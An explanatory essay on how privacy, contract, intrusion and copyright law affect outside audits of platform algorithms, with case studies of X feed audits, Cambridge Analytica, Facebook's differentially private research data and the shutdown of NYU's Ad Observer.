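# When Privacy and Data Protection Law Obstructs Independent Investigation of AI Systems

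## How outsiders test algorithms and which laws apply

Independent investigation of an AI system, or external auditing, means testing by people whom the system's operator does not employ or direct. University researchers, journalists, campaign groups and workers' organisations examine the feeds that rank social media posts, the software that sets pay on ride-hailing apps, the scoring systems that welfare agencies use to look for fraud, and chatbots such as ChatGPT. Operators seldom let outsiders see the inner workings of these systems, so most investigators study their inputs and outputs.

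Much of an algorithm's input and output is information about people. A feed shows posts that people wrote, and a fraud model scores people who claim benefits. Anyone who examines such decisions in bulk has to collect some of that information, and privacy law governs the collection. Companies and public agencies have cited that law when refusing data to investigators or shutting down their projects, often together with terms of service and rules against automated collection. In *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis*, Bodo, Helberger and colleagues (2017) describe a tool they built at the University of Amsterdam to record how online services profile people. They found that they could not study the profiling without also monitoring people.

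### Five ways to investigate from outside

The direct way to learn which posts the feed on X, formerly Twitter, promotes would be to read the ranking code, but few companies allow that. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) points out that the great majority of published audits infer a system's behaviour from its outputs, which reveals effects but little of the mechanism. Investigators who cannot read the code have five other methods.

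Scraping means using a program to open the pages of a website or app and copy their contents automatically. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research body, recommends it for descriptive findings, such as the share of search results that contain a given term. A scraper could collect large numbers of public posts from X, with their like counts, but it could not show what the algorithm picked for any particular user, because a personalised feed exists only inside an account. Researchers would also hold data on everyone whose posts they copied, without having asked them. In interviews reported in *Post-Post-API Age* (2025), some researchers said they avoid scraping because it is unreliable, and one described it as a fight with the platform.

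Test accounts, or "sock puppets" in the research literature, are accounts that the investigator creates and controls. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 of them on X from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. They wrote 14 personas from census figures and a Pew Research Center typology of voters, and gave each persona 80 accounts. A language model, GPT-4o, read the posts each account saw and decided, in character, whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. A quarter of each persona's accounts kept the baseline profile. Each of the rest differed from it in one trait that X could see or infer: location, age or gender. Because the persona's instructions stayed the same, the team could attribute differences between the groups to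 X's response to that trait.

Each account browsed two feeds: For You, which X's algorithm ranks, and Following, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. For You showed more toxic, polarising and right-leaning material than Following, but no significant increase in left-leaning posts. Controlling the accounts in this way makes the test somewhat less realistic. Bodo and colleagues argued that without a comparison against real users, nobody can tell whether effects found on artificial profiles also apply to them.

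In data donation, volunteers share what a service shows them or holds about them. Some install a browser add-on. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), an experiment with altered feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit, used one that sent the text of the first 50 to 100 posts or comments to the researchers' server. Of 17,095 people who installed it, 9,386 kept it for at least a week. Other volunteers download the file that a platform holds on them. *Best practices for studies using digital data donation* describes the usual steps. The participant consents, requests the file, runs software on their own computer to extract the relevant parts, and reviews the result before sending it. Some studies also let participants delete items before sending. Donation shows what real people saw, but the volunteers are rarely representative of the public, and the data they donate includes other people's words.

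An access request is a person's demand, under Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for the data an organisation holds about them. A user of X could ask what the company has recorded about their interests, which they could not learn by watching their feed. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a study of Uber's pay system, used such requests because observers outside a company cannot see what data it collects or how it scores people from it. The answer mostly concerns the person who asked, so this method exposes the fewest bystanders, but the company compiles the answer itself. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025) found the process satisfactory at nearly all the major services it examined. However, a comparison of replies from 2018 and 2023 showed that Amazon and Apple had left data out of the earlier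 ones, which someone with only the 2018 reply could not easily have known.

Last, the operator may grant access itself, usually through a research interface that answers queries from approved researchers. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, tested two of these interfaces. They ran test accounts on Instagram and TikTok around the 2024 American and 2025 German elections, saved everything the platforms sent to the browser, and then looked for the same posts through the interfaces. TikTok's returned about 75% of the posts and Meta's about 50%. For the posts that were found, TikTok's interface supplied 17% of the accompanying data fields and Meta's supplied 42%. The sample was small, with only two accounts viewing political content, and Meta has since loosened the rule that caused much of the Instagram gap. Political posts disappeared more often than others. When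 the TikTok posts were rechecked in March 2025, 54% of the political ones were still online, against 79% of the rest, and the interface no longer returns posts that have gone offline. Operator-granted access does have advantages for the people in the data, because Meta replaces account identifiers with substitutes and keeps programmed analysis inside a closed computing environment.

### Why a feed study captures people who never took part

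Researchers who use test accounts still collect other people's posts, because those posts make up the feeds they study. Bekavac and Mayer argue that their own use of test accounts protects everyone's privacy because the viewers are invented, but their collection held more than 4,000 posts, and five of the TikTok creators in it were under 18.

The X study shows how hard it would be to leave such people out. Its main measure is an amplification ratio. For a type of content, say political posts, Morosini and colleagues worked out the average share of that type in each feed and compared the two:

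amplification = (share in For You ÷ share in Following − 1) × 100%

If political posts made up 20% of Following and 30% of For You, the amplification would be 50%. Measuring either share requires classifying each post, which requires its text. Each time a post appeared, more than 200,000 times in all, the program therefore recorded its text, the poster's handle, the time, and the numbers of likes, reposts and replies. Software then labelled each post as toxic or not, polarising or not, and politically left, right, neutral or none of these. The study also used posters' follower counts to test whether the feed favours people with a large audience. The posts also passed through OpenAI's GPT-4o, which chose the accounts' reactions.

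The resulting file lists people's posts and handles beside a label for each post's politics. The team could hardly have asked these people first, because it learned whose posts would appear only when X served them. The team had an exception from an ethics board, and its accounts posted nothing, which limited the disturbance to other users.

Deleting user handles does not reliably anonymise public posts, because searching for a sentence from a post will often reveal who wrote it. Bodo and colleagues instead built a browser tool, Robin, that recorded traffic only from approved websites, and they wrote filters for each site to remove passwords, card details, private correspondence and the personal data of people who had not consented. This can work for a study of what one volunteer reads, but not for a study of which authors a feed promotes, because the filters would remove those authors' data.

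### The vocabulary of data protection law

The GDPR, which has applied since 2018 and has a close counterpart in UK law, protects personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This includes public posts. *PETLP* (Oh, Vrakas and colleagues, 2025) explains that data is personal if it can identify someone, directly or indirectly, even if anyone can read it. Nearly everything a researcher does with personal data, from copying a post to publishing a result, is "processing" under the regulation.

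The controller is the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data and is responsible for that processing. X is the controller for its feed, and a university whose staff copy the feed becomes the controller for the copy. Oh and colleagues propose treating the individual researchers as joint controllers with their university, but this is not settled practice.

Every controller needs one of the six legal bases for processing in Article 6, of which consent is the best known. Universities with a statutory research mandate commonly rely on a task in the public interest. Private bodies commonly rely on "legitimate interests", which they must weigh against the interests and rights of the people concerned. A feed study can therefore be lawful even if the people who wrote the posts never agreed to it. Article 89 also relaxes several duties for scientific research that has proper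 safeguards.

Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing special-category data, such as data on ethnicity, health, religion, political opinion or sexuality, unless a listed exception applies. Oh and colleagues read recent rulings by the EU's Court of Justice as extending this stricter rule to any data from which such a trait could be inferred, even if the inference is wrong. On that reading, the left and right labels in the X study would be special-category data if the GDPR applied. It is less clear whether it did, because the study was an American project about an American election. Oh and colleagues hold that the GDPR protects the data of people located in the EU wherever the researcher works. But Article 3 covers bodies based outside the EU only if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

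### Four kinds of law and who enforces them

National regulators enforce data protection law. Under the GDPR, they can order a controller to stop processing or to erase data, and can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. People whose data a controller has mishandled can complain to the regulator or sue for compensation. An investigator who copies a feed, or the investigator's employer, faces these risks. The platform does not normally enforce this law, but it is also a controller and faces the same penalties if it hands data over unlawfully. It therefore has reason to be cautious, but it can also cite this risk to refuse access when the danger is slight.

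Terms of service are the contract a company sets for users of its product, and many ban scraping and fake accounts. Only the company can enforce them. It can sue for breach of contract or, without going to court, close the investigator's accounts. Because of this risk, Morosini and colleagues consulted a law clinic about the legality of their method, and programmed their accounts to pause as a human reader would and to connect from internet addresses that matched their supposed homes. Volunteers' consent to share their data does not remove the risk, because it does not change the platform's contract. Research interfaces also have their own terms. TikTok's require researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete anything no longer available through the interface. This respects the wishes of people who take down a post, but it also erases evidence of what the platform promoted.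 Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge that their own check of the interfaces touched on clauses in the platforms' research terms.

Computer-intrusion law makes it a crime to enter a computer system without authorisation. In the United States the main statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, under which prosecutors can seek prison sentences and companies can sue for their losses. *New Paper*, in which the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports summarises its work on audits, says the statute has kept some researchers from trying to probe an algorithm. American courts have since narrowed the statute's reach. Laws against fraud can cause similar problems. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) lists test accounts and false inputs among the research methods that depend on deceiving a person or a platform's software.

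The person who writes a post initially owns the copyright in it, and European courts have held that even an eleven-word extract can be protected. In the EU, the platform may also own a database right in the whole collection if it invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. Either owner can sue to stop the copying and claim damages. A 2019 EU directive makes an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of material. Its Article 3 allows research organisations to copy material they can lawfully access, and contracts cannot override this permission. Everyone else depends on Article 4, which does not apply if the owner has opted out with a machine-readable notice. Using the same scraper may therefore be lawful for a university but infringe copyright for a newspaper or a commercial auditing firm. Neither article affects the GDPR, so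 the university must still comply with it.

### The Digital Services Act

*The legal significance of independent research based on Article 40 DSA* observes that for a long time no law required private platforms to share information with researchers. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 regulation, changed that for the biggest platforms. The European Commission designates a platform or search engine as a very large service when at least 45 million people in the EU, about a tenth of the population, use it each month. The Commission's list, updated on 6 November 2026, has 28 services, including X, with 115.1 million monthly users by its own count, and ChatGPT, which was added as a search engine on 31 August.

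Every year, designated services must assess the "systemic risks" that arise from their design, their algorithms or the way people use them. The act names four groups of risks (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*): the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. A service that breaches these duties can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The protection of personal data is one of the fundamental rights covered, so researchers may examine a platform's misuse of data as a risk under the act.

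The definition matters to outsiders because Article 40 gives researchers rights to data from these services on the condition that they study systemic risks in the EU. Research on whether a feed favours one party before a European election easily meets that condition. Bekavac and Mayer report that platforms have rejected applicants on the ground that their projects did not exclusively study such risks.

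### Forbidden, permitted at a cost, or the company's own choice

When an operator says the law blocks a study, it may be describing any of three situations. In one, the law forbids the study as designed. For example, no exception covers a commercial auditor in the EU who copies posts from a site whose owner has reserved its text and data mining rights, or a researcher who sorts people by religion without meeting any of the conditions in Article 9 of the GDPR. An operator that refuses such a study is following the law, and the study can proceed only if its design or the law changes.

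In other cases the law permits the study, but complying may involve paperwork, delay or lost detail. The Robin team could lawfully monitor volunteers' browsing once it had written its filters, restricted its list of websites and obtained informed consent. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) finds that the EU's DSA makes data easier to obtain, but the GDPR then makes it slower and harder to use, partly because researchers struggle to say in advance what minimum amount of data they will need. A university with a legal department can usually handle these burdens, but a freelance reporter may not be able to.

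Companies also sometimes make a choice of their own and cite the law as the reason. Meta has left age-restricted posts out of its research library on the grounds that they are not "publicly accessible", but this is Meta's own reading of a phrase that the DSA does not clearly define. The library's cut-off for small accounts is a similar case, though a company could defend it as protection for people who never sought an audience. Meta lowered the follower threshold for full inclusion from 25,000 to 1,000 in November 2024 and to 100 a year later, while the GDPR's definition of personal data stayed the same. The 25,000 threshold excluded about 49% of the posts in Bekavac and Mayer's Instagram sample, and the newest one would exclude about 2.5%.

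A company that refuses a study on privacy grounds may be acting in good faith. Because the rules are vague and fines are proportional to turnover, a careful lawyer may well advise it to refuse a study that a court would have allowed. To tell whether the law required the refusal or the company merely preferred it, one has to know which provision the company relied on, whether that provision binds the company or the investigator, and whether a narrower measure, such as removing some fields or asking for better security, would have satisfied it.

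## Cambridge Analytica and Facebook's data release for academics

Facebook had an unusually good reason to be wary of academics who asked for its users' data. In 2014 a lecturer at the University of Cambridge used an app from his laboratory to collect information on tens of millions of people, almost none of whom had used it, and supplied the results to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The scandal broke in 2018 and shaped how Facebook interpreted privacy law for years, even in a project it set up with academics to share data safely.

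### From a university laboratory to voter profiles

Researchers at the University of Cambridge's Psychometrics Centre had found that the public pages a person "likes" on Facebook predict their scores on five personality traits. Cambridge Analytica, which sold voter profiling to American campaigns, wanted to use this finding commercially. In early 2014, people from its British affiliate, SCL Elections, approached Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the university. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, described what happened next in its 2019 complaint, *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC*.

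Kogan already had a Facebook app for his laboratory. Facebook's rules at the time let an app collect data from its users and also from their Facebook friends, even if those friends had never used it. Facebook announced in April 2014 that it would stop apps from collecting friends' data, but it gave existing apps another year, which made Kogan's app valuable. In May he founded a company, Global Science Research, separate from his university post, and converted the app for the company's use.

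A survey firm recruited Americans and paid them a few dollars to answer questions and give the app access to their Facebook accounts. Half of them refused at first. Kogan and his partners then promised that the app would not download people's names "or any other identifiable information", but it downloaded their Facebook user IDs, which lead to their profiles. Kogan trained a model on the participants' answers and likes, used it to estimate the personalities of friends who had not answered the questions, and matched the scores to voter records. Between 250,000 and 270,000 people used the app. They had 50 to 65 million friends in total, or 185 to 260 per participant, and at least 30 million of those friends were identifiable people in the United States.

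After press reports in December 2015, Facebook demanded that everyone involved delete the data. Kogan and SCL certified that they had deleted it, but the FTC alleged in 2019 that others still held the data or models built from it. Kogan and Cambridge Analytica's former chief executive settled with the FTC, which found in December 2019 that the company, by then bankrupt, had deceived the app's users.

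Much of this could happen again in a better-intentioned study. The participants could not consent for their friends, Kogan's university post did not guarantee how he would use the data, and once the files had left Facebook, a signed promise to delete them could not undo the release. A platform cannot tell for certain from a research proposal whether an applicant is careful or dishonest, and if it guesses wrong, the harm falls on users who never met the researcher. These risks are a serious argument for keeping individual records inside the company.

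The Cambridge Analytica scandal is a weak argument against independent investigation. Kogan was profiling voters under a commercial contract, not examining how Facebook chose what to show them. Facebook's interface had also offered friends' data to app developers whether or not they did research. A rule to prevent such misuse would limit which personal details leave the company and require checks on the people who receive them, but it would not need to stop anyone from counting how many people saw a false story.

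### What the 2019 FTC order required

In July 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated a 2012 FTC privacy order, without admitting or denying the claims. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) also changed the company's obligations.

One rule in the order covers non-public information, meaning profile details and posts that a user has restricted with a privacy setting. Before Facebook shares this information with an outsider in a way that materially exceeds the user's settings, it must tell the user plainly, outside its general privacy policy, and obtain express consent. Nearly anyone who receives user data from Facebook counts as an outsider. The order exempts some recipients, including service providers working at Facebook's direction and those who need the data to comply with the law, but it has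 no exemption for academics.

Facebook must also require outside app developers to certify every year which data they use and why. It must cut off those who fail to certify, monitor the rest and act on violations. It must review the privacy risks of every new product or practice before introducing it, and an independent assessor must examine the whole privacy programme every two years for 20 years. When Facebook confirms that an outsider has misused the data of 500 or more users, it must send its record of the incident to the assessor and the FTC within 30 days, according to the agency's announcement of the settlement.

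None of these provisions forbids research. The consent rule does not apply to posts that users made public, and it is hard to see how it would apply to a count of the people who clicked a link. However, a company that had just paid $5 billion was likely to interpret the order cautiously, and Facebook later cited it when shutting down a New York University study of political advertising.

### Two months became twenty

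Gary King, a Harvard political scientist, was visiting Facebook to ask for research data when the Cambridge Analytica story broke. In the slides for *Statistically Valid Inferences from Privacy Protected Data*, a 2020 talk by King, Evans and colleagues, he calls the visit "the worst timed lobby effort in history". Three days later, he received a request for a study of the 2016 election.

King and Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, later led Social Science One, a project launched in 2018 to give academics Facebook data. Charitable foundations supported the project. It chose the researchers, and Facebook could neither veto them nor review their findings before publication. In July 2018 Facebook committed to sharing data that would let researchers study misinformation, according to *New privacy-protected Facebook data for independent research* by Facebook's Nayak (2020).

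King and Persily, the co-chairs of Social Science One, expected the data release to take two months, but it took twenty (*Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*). By May 2019 they had approved more than sixty researchers, who then waited for the data. In September Social Science One announced an interim file of about 32 million links, but its figures covered only public sharing, so researchers could not use it to tell how many people had seen or clicked a link. Poynter (2019) noted that the file arrived just before a reported deadline from the project's funders. In December the co-chairs and their European advisers complained on Social Science One's blog that platforms had made independent research into problems such as disinformation "virtually impossible".

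Some of the delay arose because Facebook had no system for sharing data on this scale, and dozens of employees had to build one. But King and Persily describe the company's reading of the GDPR and of its FTC obligations as the greatest barrier. Facebook sometimes took the position that these rules barred researchers from analysing individual-level data, even in de-identified or aggregated form.

That reading of the GDPR was hard to defend. The regulation does not apply to statistics that identify nobody, and it allows research on personal data with proper safeguards. King and Persily pointed to guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, which they read as supporting this kind of sharing. Facebook did have a narrower point, because a table that breaks down the readers of each link by month, country, age and gender will contain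 many counts of one or two. A neighbour who knows the only plausible reader of an obscure website could learn from a count of one that this person had read the link.

King and Persily had thought that grouping the data by link, vetting the researchers and monitoring their analyses would deal with such risks, but they conceded that they would not pay the fine if they were wrong. They asked the European Commission and the FTC for clearly defined safe harbours and for a legal duty on platforms to share data. The EU later created such a duty in the DSA. They call differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics, "a technological solution to a political problem", but accepted it in the meantime because Facebook considered it legally safe.

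### How noise hides one person's contribution

Facebook released the full data set in February 2020. It covered 38 million links, each shared publicly more than about 100 times between January 2017 and July 2019. For each link, Facebook's *Private environment data tables* lists how many people viewed, clicked, shared, liked or commented on it, broken down by month, country, age bracket and gender. The data also divided American users by "political page affinity", an estimate of their politics based on the pages they were connected to.

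Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change what an organisation publishes. Karrer, Kifer and colleagues (2022), in *Exact Privacy Analysis of the Gaussian Sparse Histogram Mechanism*, give the standard definition:

P(M(X) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(X′) ∈ S) + δ

M is the procedure that turns the original records into published tables, including the random noise. X and X′ are two versions of the records, identical except that one lacks a single person's data. S is any set of tables that the procedure might produce. The inequality must hold for every S, and also when X and X′ are swapped. Larger values of ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) give weaker protection. If both were zero, the published tables would be equally likely with or without the person's data, and so would contain no information about anyone.

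Suppose 1,000 women in one age bracket in France viewed a link in a given month, and Marie was one of them. Without her the count would be 999. Facebook draws a random number from a bell curve centred on zero and adds it to the count. According to the data set's codebook, the noise on views has a standard deviation of 2,228, so the published figure might be 2,310. Even someone who knew about the other 999 women could not tell whether Marie had viewed the link, because a true count of 1,000 is about 0.03% more likely than 999 to produce that figure.

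Facebook needed much more noise than it would take to hide a single view, because Marie appears in many rows and someone who knew her habits could look for a faint trace of her in all of them. The 99th percentile of activity in the codebook is 51,914 views. The traces add up in proportion to the square root of the number of rows, so a user at that level shifts the data by √51,914, or about 228, which is a tenth of the noise. Karrer and colleagues calculate a resulting guarantee of ε = 0.349 with δ = 1 in 100,000. Since e^0.349 is about 1.42, that person's views make no outcome more than 1.42 times as likely, apart from the tiny allowance δ.

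The most active 1% of users get weaker protection, and the guarantee weakens when someone combines views with clicks, shares and the other actions. For that combination, the privacy specialist Ted's figures in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* put ε at 1.69 for 96.6% of users, which allows a factor of about 5.4. Kogan's method would still have failed on these tables, because they have no rows for individual people and don't list the pages each person liked.

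### Which questions survived the noise

The noise is the same size whether half a million people viewed a link or nobody did. For a single row, the published number falls within about 4,400 of the true one 95% of the time. That hardly matters for a popular link, but it swamps an obscure one, as these invented cases show:

| What the researcher wants to measure | True views | Standard deviation of noise | 95% range of the result |
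|---|---|---|---|
| Popular link, one row | 500,000 | 2,228 | 495,600 to 504,400 |
| Obscure link, one row | 500 | 2,228 | −3,900 to 4,900 |
| Average of 10,000 obscure links, one row each | 500 | 22 | 456 to 544 |
| One link, all US users, one month | 500,000 | 25,000 | 451,000 to 549,000 |

The obscure link would show a negative number of views about 41% of the time. A researcher could not tell which age group first saw a small hoax, or whether anyone in a given group saw it at all. The average of 10,000 such links is usable because the random errors largely cancel, as long as the researcher does not choose the links based on their noisy counts. The last case is less precise than the first because an American total for one month is the sum of 126 rows (seven age categories, three genders and six political categories), each with its own noise.

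The noise therefore did little harm to studies of whole news sources. *Uncovering the structure of the French media ecosystem* (2021) used an early version of the data to estimate how popular different outlets were on Facebook, and found the noise low enough for reliable results. Ratios such as clicks per view need more care, because a denominator near zero can produce absurd values. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) dealt with this by measuring how large each denominator was relative to its noise and calculating worst-case error ranges.

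Noise can also bias ordinary statistical methods. If true view counts varied between links as much as the noise did, a simple regression on the published counts would understate the real effect by half. Georgina Evans and King developed corrections for such errors in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases* (2022), but the corrected estimates have wider margins of uncertainty. King and Persily compare the result to working with a large sample instead of the complete data, but acknowledge that the noise hides small groups and may rule out some valid questions.

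The cut-off at 100 public shares did more damage to estimates of how much fake news people clicked on Facebook. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) explains that Facebook added a little noise to each link's public share count and included only links whose noisy count was above 100. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2021), in *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, compared the data with a representative panel of internet users. Fake news made up 2.5% of clicks from Facebook in the panel in December 2018, but 10% in the Facebook data. People who see a fake news link are more likely to share it publicly than people who see other links, so the cut-off removed more of the other links. When the team applied the same cut-off to the panel, its figure rose to 7%. Differences between mobile and desktop use were one possible explanation for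 the remaining gap of three percentage points.

### Half of American users were missing

The gap had another cause. Facebook had left about half of its American users out of the research data. In August 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, noticed that the data did not match figures Facebook had made public, as Feinberg reported in the *Independent*. Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021) identifies the source of those figures as the Widely Viewed Content Report, Facebook's list of the most-seen material on the site. Giglietto alerted the company, which acknowledged the omission in September.

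The missing half consisted of people with no political page affinity score. *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (Alba, 2021) reported that the data covered only users who engaged with political pages enough to reveal their leanings. Facebook apologised by email and on a call with 47 people, according to *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (ETCentric, 2021). King told the *Washington Post* that at least 110 researchers had received the data by then, in remarks repeated in *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data* (Slashdot). Persily, who had left the scheme the year before, called the error "a fundamental breach of promises".

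Comparisons between left-leaning and right-leaning Americans should have held up reasonably well, since those users had scores, and the error did not affect other countries. But claims about Americans in general were unreliable. Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner added a notice to their published paper, *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019*, that its results described only the half of users with scores. Allen and colleagues report in their *Addendum* (2022) that with the corrected data, the share of clicks going to fake news fell from 10% to 7%, exactly the panel's figure. The overstatement caused by the cut-off shrank from fourfold to threefold. Facebook's mistake had made the company look worse than it was, which is some evidence against deliberate manipulation.

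Researchers had little chance of catching the error from the tables alone. Random noise averages out over many rows, so it does not conceal the loss of half the population. But noticing the loss requires knowing what the total should be, and only Facebook held the original records. Recruiting volunteers and looking for their known clicks in the data would not have worked either, because differential privacy is designed to prevent that kind of search. That left comparison with outside data. Allen and colleagues had made such a comparison and found a real discrepancy, but their panel differed from Facebook's data in enough ways that the discrepancy could have had an innocent explanation. Giglietto succeeded because Facebook had published a second set of figures about the same users.

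Someone with access to the original records could have found the problem by counting the American users behind the tables and comparing the number with Facebook's own user statistics. This check would not have revealed any individual to the researchers. Social Science One had won the right to choose who used the data, but it depended on Facebook to prepare the data correctly. Cody Buntain, a researcher quoted in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*, concluded that he and his colleagues should have demanded more proof that the data were valid.

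## Facebook's shutdown of the NYU political ad study

Giglietto noticed that half of American users were missing from Facebook's research data by comparing it with other figures. Researchers at New York University (NYU) gathered their own data on political advertising to compare with Facebook's. Volunteers installed a browser add-on, Ad Observer, which sent the team copies of the ads Facebook showed them. On 3 August 2021 Facebook closed the researchers' accounts, citing its privacy obligations under the 2019 FTC order. Two days later, an FTC official told the company that the order had not required this.

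### The 2019 block on ProPublica's tool

Facebook users can open a menu on an ad and read a short explanation of why they are seeing it, which partly reveals how the advertiser chose its audience. ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, wrote a browser add-on to collect these explanations. Whenever one of more than 16,000 volunteers scrolled past an ad, the add-on copied the ad's text and picture, opened the menu and copied the explanation. ProPublica gathered more than 100,000 political ads this way for a searchable database.

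In early 2019 the tool stopped working, as did similar ones from Mozilla and the campaign group Who Targets Me. Facebook had added code that made the explanation button ignore clicks made by software. A spokesperson called this a routine update to stop add-ons from exposing people's information. But Facebook had not put the same filter on liking a page, watching a video or clicking through an ad, all of which fraudsters automate. The company said it had other defences against automating those actions.

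That same month, ProPublica had found four groups running political ads that were missing from Facebook's public archive. Facebook cancelled the ads after ProPublica asked about them. The archive also left out how advertisers targeted people by race, religion or party. Facebook said that publishing those categories could expose people's information, but did not explain how.

### How Ad Observer worked and what it found

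NYU researchers took over ProPublica's project and extended it to YouTube, according to The Markup, a news site with a similar tool. Laura Edelson, a doctoral student, and Damon McCoy, an associate professor of computer science, led the work. They had more than 6,500 volunteers by October 2020, Fox Business reported in *Facebook seeks shutdown of NYU research into political ad targeting* (2020).

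The add-on looked for ads in a volunteer's feed and guessed which ones were political. It sent the team each ad with its accompanying data and Facebook's explanation of the targeting. It did not collect personal posts or information about friends, and it did not build a profile of the volunteer on its servers, according to Mozilla's *Why Facebook’s claims about the Ad Observer are wrong*. Sharing demographic details was optional and off by default. Volunteers could see what the add-on had collected.

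The team combined the volunteers' data with Facebook's Ad Library, a public archive that the company said held all political ads. The library did not show how advertisers had targeted their ads, but the volunteers' data supplied some of that information. The team published the results on the Ad Observatory, a website that local reporters used to follow political advertising in their states.

Volunteers' copies can also expose mistakes in the library. If Facebook fails to recognise an ad as political, the ad never enters the library, and searching the library alone cannot reveal the omission. The NYU team's studies showed that tens of thousands of political ads were missing, according to a 2022 white paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University whose lawyers represented Edelson and McCoy. The volunteers' data can prove that a particular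 ad is missing, but it cannot provide a reliable total because a few thousand volunteers cannot represent everyone on Facebook.

### From the first warning to the closed accounts

Facebook says it warned the team in the summer of 2020 that the add-on would violate its terms, which forbid automated data collection without its permission. On 16 October, less than three weeks before the US presidential election, it sent a formal letter demanding that Edelson and McCoy stop using the tool and take down their earlier results (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2021). It set a deadline of 30 November, and Edelson publicly refused to comply. Rob Leathern, a Facebook product director, was already citing the FTC order to defend the demand, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Tells NYU To Halt Political Research Project*.

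The two sides kept talking for eight months after the deadline. Facebook then closed the accounts of Edelson, McCoy and the project's lead engineer, hours after Edelson told the company that the team was studying disinformation about the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Edelson called Facebook's privacy justification a pretext. The timing is suspicious, but Facebook had objected to the add-on months before the attack.

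Without accounts, the team lost access to the Ad Library's research interface and to CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool for tracking how people respond to posts. Edelson said more than two dozen other researchers and journalists who got ad data through the project also lost access to that data, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook shuts down research, blames user privacy rules* (2021).

### What the FTC order did and did not require

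In *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy* (2021), Mike Clark, a product management director at Facebook, wrote that the company had acted to stop unauthorised scraping "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order". Readers could easily take this to mean that the order left Facebook no choice.

Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, rejected that claim in a 5 August letter to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree* (2021), Levine wrote that the order "does not bar Facebook from creating exceptions for good-faith research". He added that Facebook had by then corrected the record, but complained that it had publicly invoked the order without telling the bureau, a week after its general counsel had promised timely communication.

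Facebook corrected its position, telling *Wired* that the order required it to run a comprehensive privacy programme and that the researchers had violated that programme. Columbia Journalism Review reported this along with criticism from Jonathan Mayer, a Princeton professor of computer science and law, who called the legal argument "bogus". Mayer pointed out that the order restricts how Facebook shares people's information and does not stop users from volunteering what they see. Kogan's app, by contrast, had received friends' data from Facebook's own interface.

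Facebook's corrected position is accurate, but it concedes that the order did not require the shutdown. The order obliges Facebook to have a privacy programme, and Facebook decides whether that programme allows exceptions for researchers. The company was therefore enforcing its own ban on automated collection, which it was free to relax.

Facebook's caution after the 2019 settlement is still understandable, because the FTC had not publicly said before August 2021 that research exceptions were acceptable. Levine's letter also did not provide the safe harbour (a promise of protection on set conditions) that King and Persily had requested. Levine did not define good-faith research or promise that the FTC would never hold Facebook responsible for a research project that went wrong, and declined to settle the dispute over Ad Observer itself.

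### The people who had not consented

Facebook's best argument, which did not depend on the FTC order, was that the add-on collected information about people who had never installed it. Clark wrote that this included usernames and links to profiles, and that some of the information was not publicly visible on Facebook. The volunteers' consent did not cover those people. The technology blog Techdirt (2020) said it was understandable that the company might be wary, since Kogan had also been an academic at a respected university who asked people to install something. Stratechery's *Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory, Facebook’s FTC Decrees, Tradeoffs and Politics* went further, arguing that Facebook was right about the central issue but had handled it badly.

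Facebook itself said that most of the non-consenting "users" were advertisers. In a statement to the news site Protocol, quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, McCoy replied that these advertisers had agreed to make their ads public. That is convincing for a campaign or a company, which pays to reach strangers and has little claim to keep its message private, but less so for a private citizen who buys one small ad. Facebook's wording also implies that some of the users were not advertisers. Facebook can, for example, show an ad alongside the names of friends who like the advertiser's page, and a carelessly designed tool could copy those names.

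Anyone can check the published code to see whether Ad Observer was careless in this way. Mozilla reviewed the add-on twice before recommending it, examining the code and the consent screens, and the NYU team made changes in response. Mozilla concluded that the tool respected users' privacy. Mozilla was not neutral, because it campaigns for advertising transparency and Facebook had blocked Mozilla's own tool in 2019. But Facebook could have pointed to any line in the public code that captured a bystander's data, and Clark did not cite one in the post.

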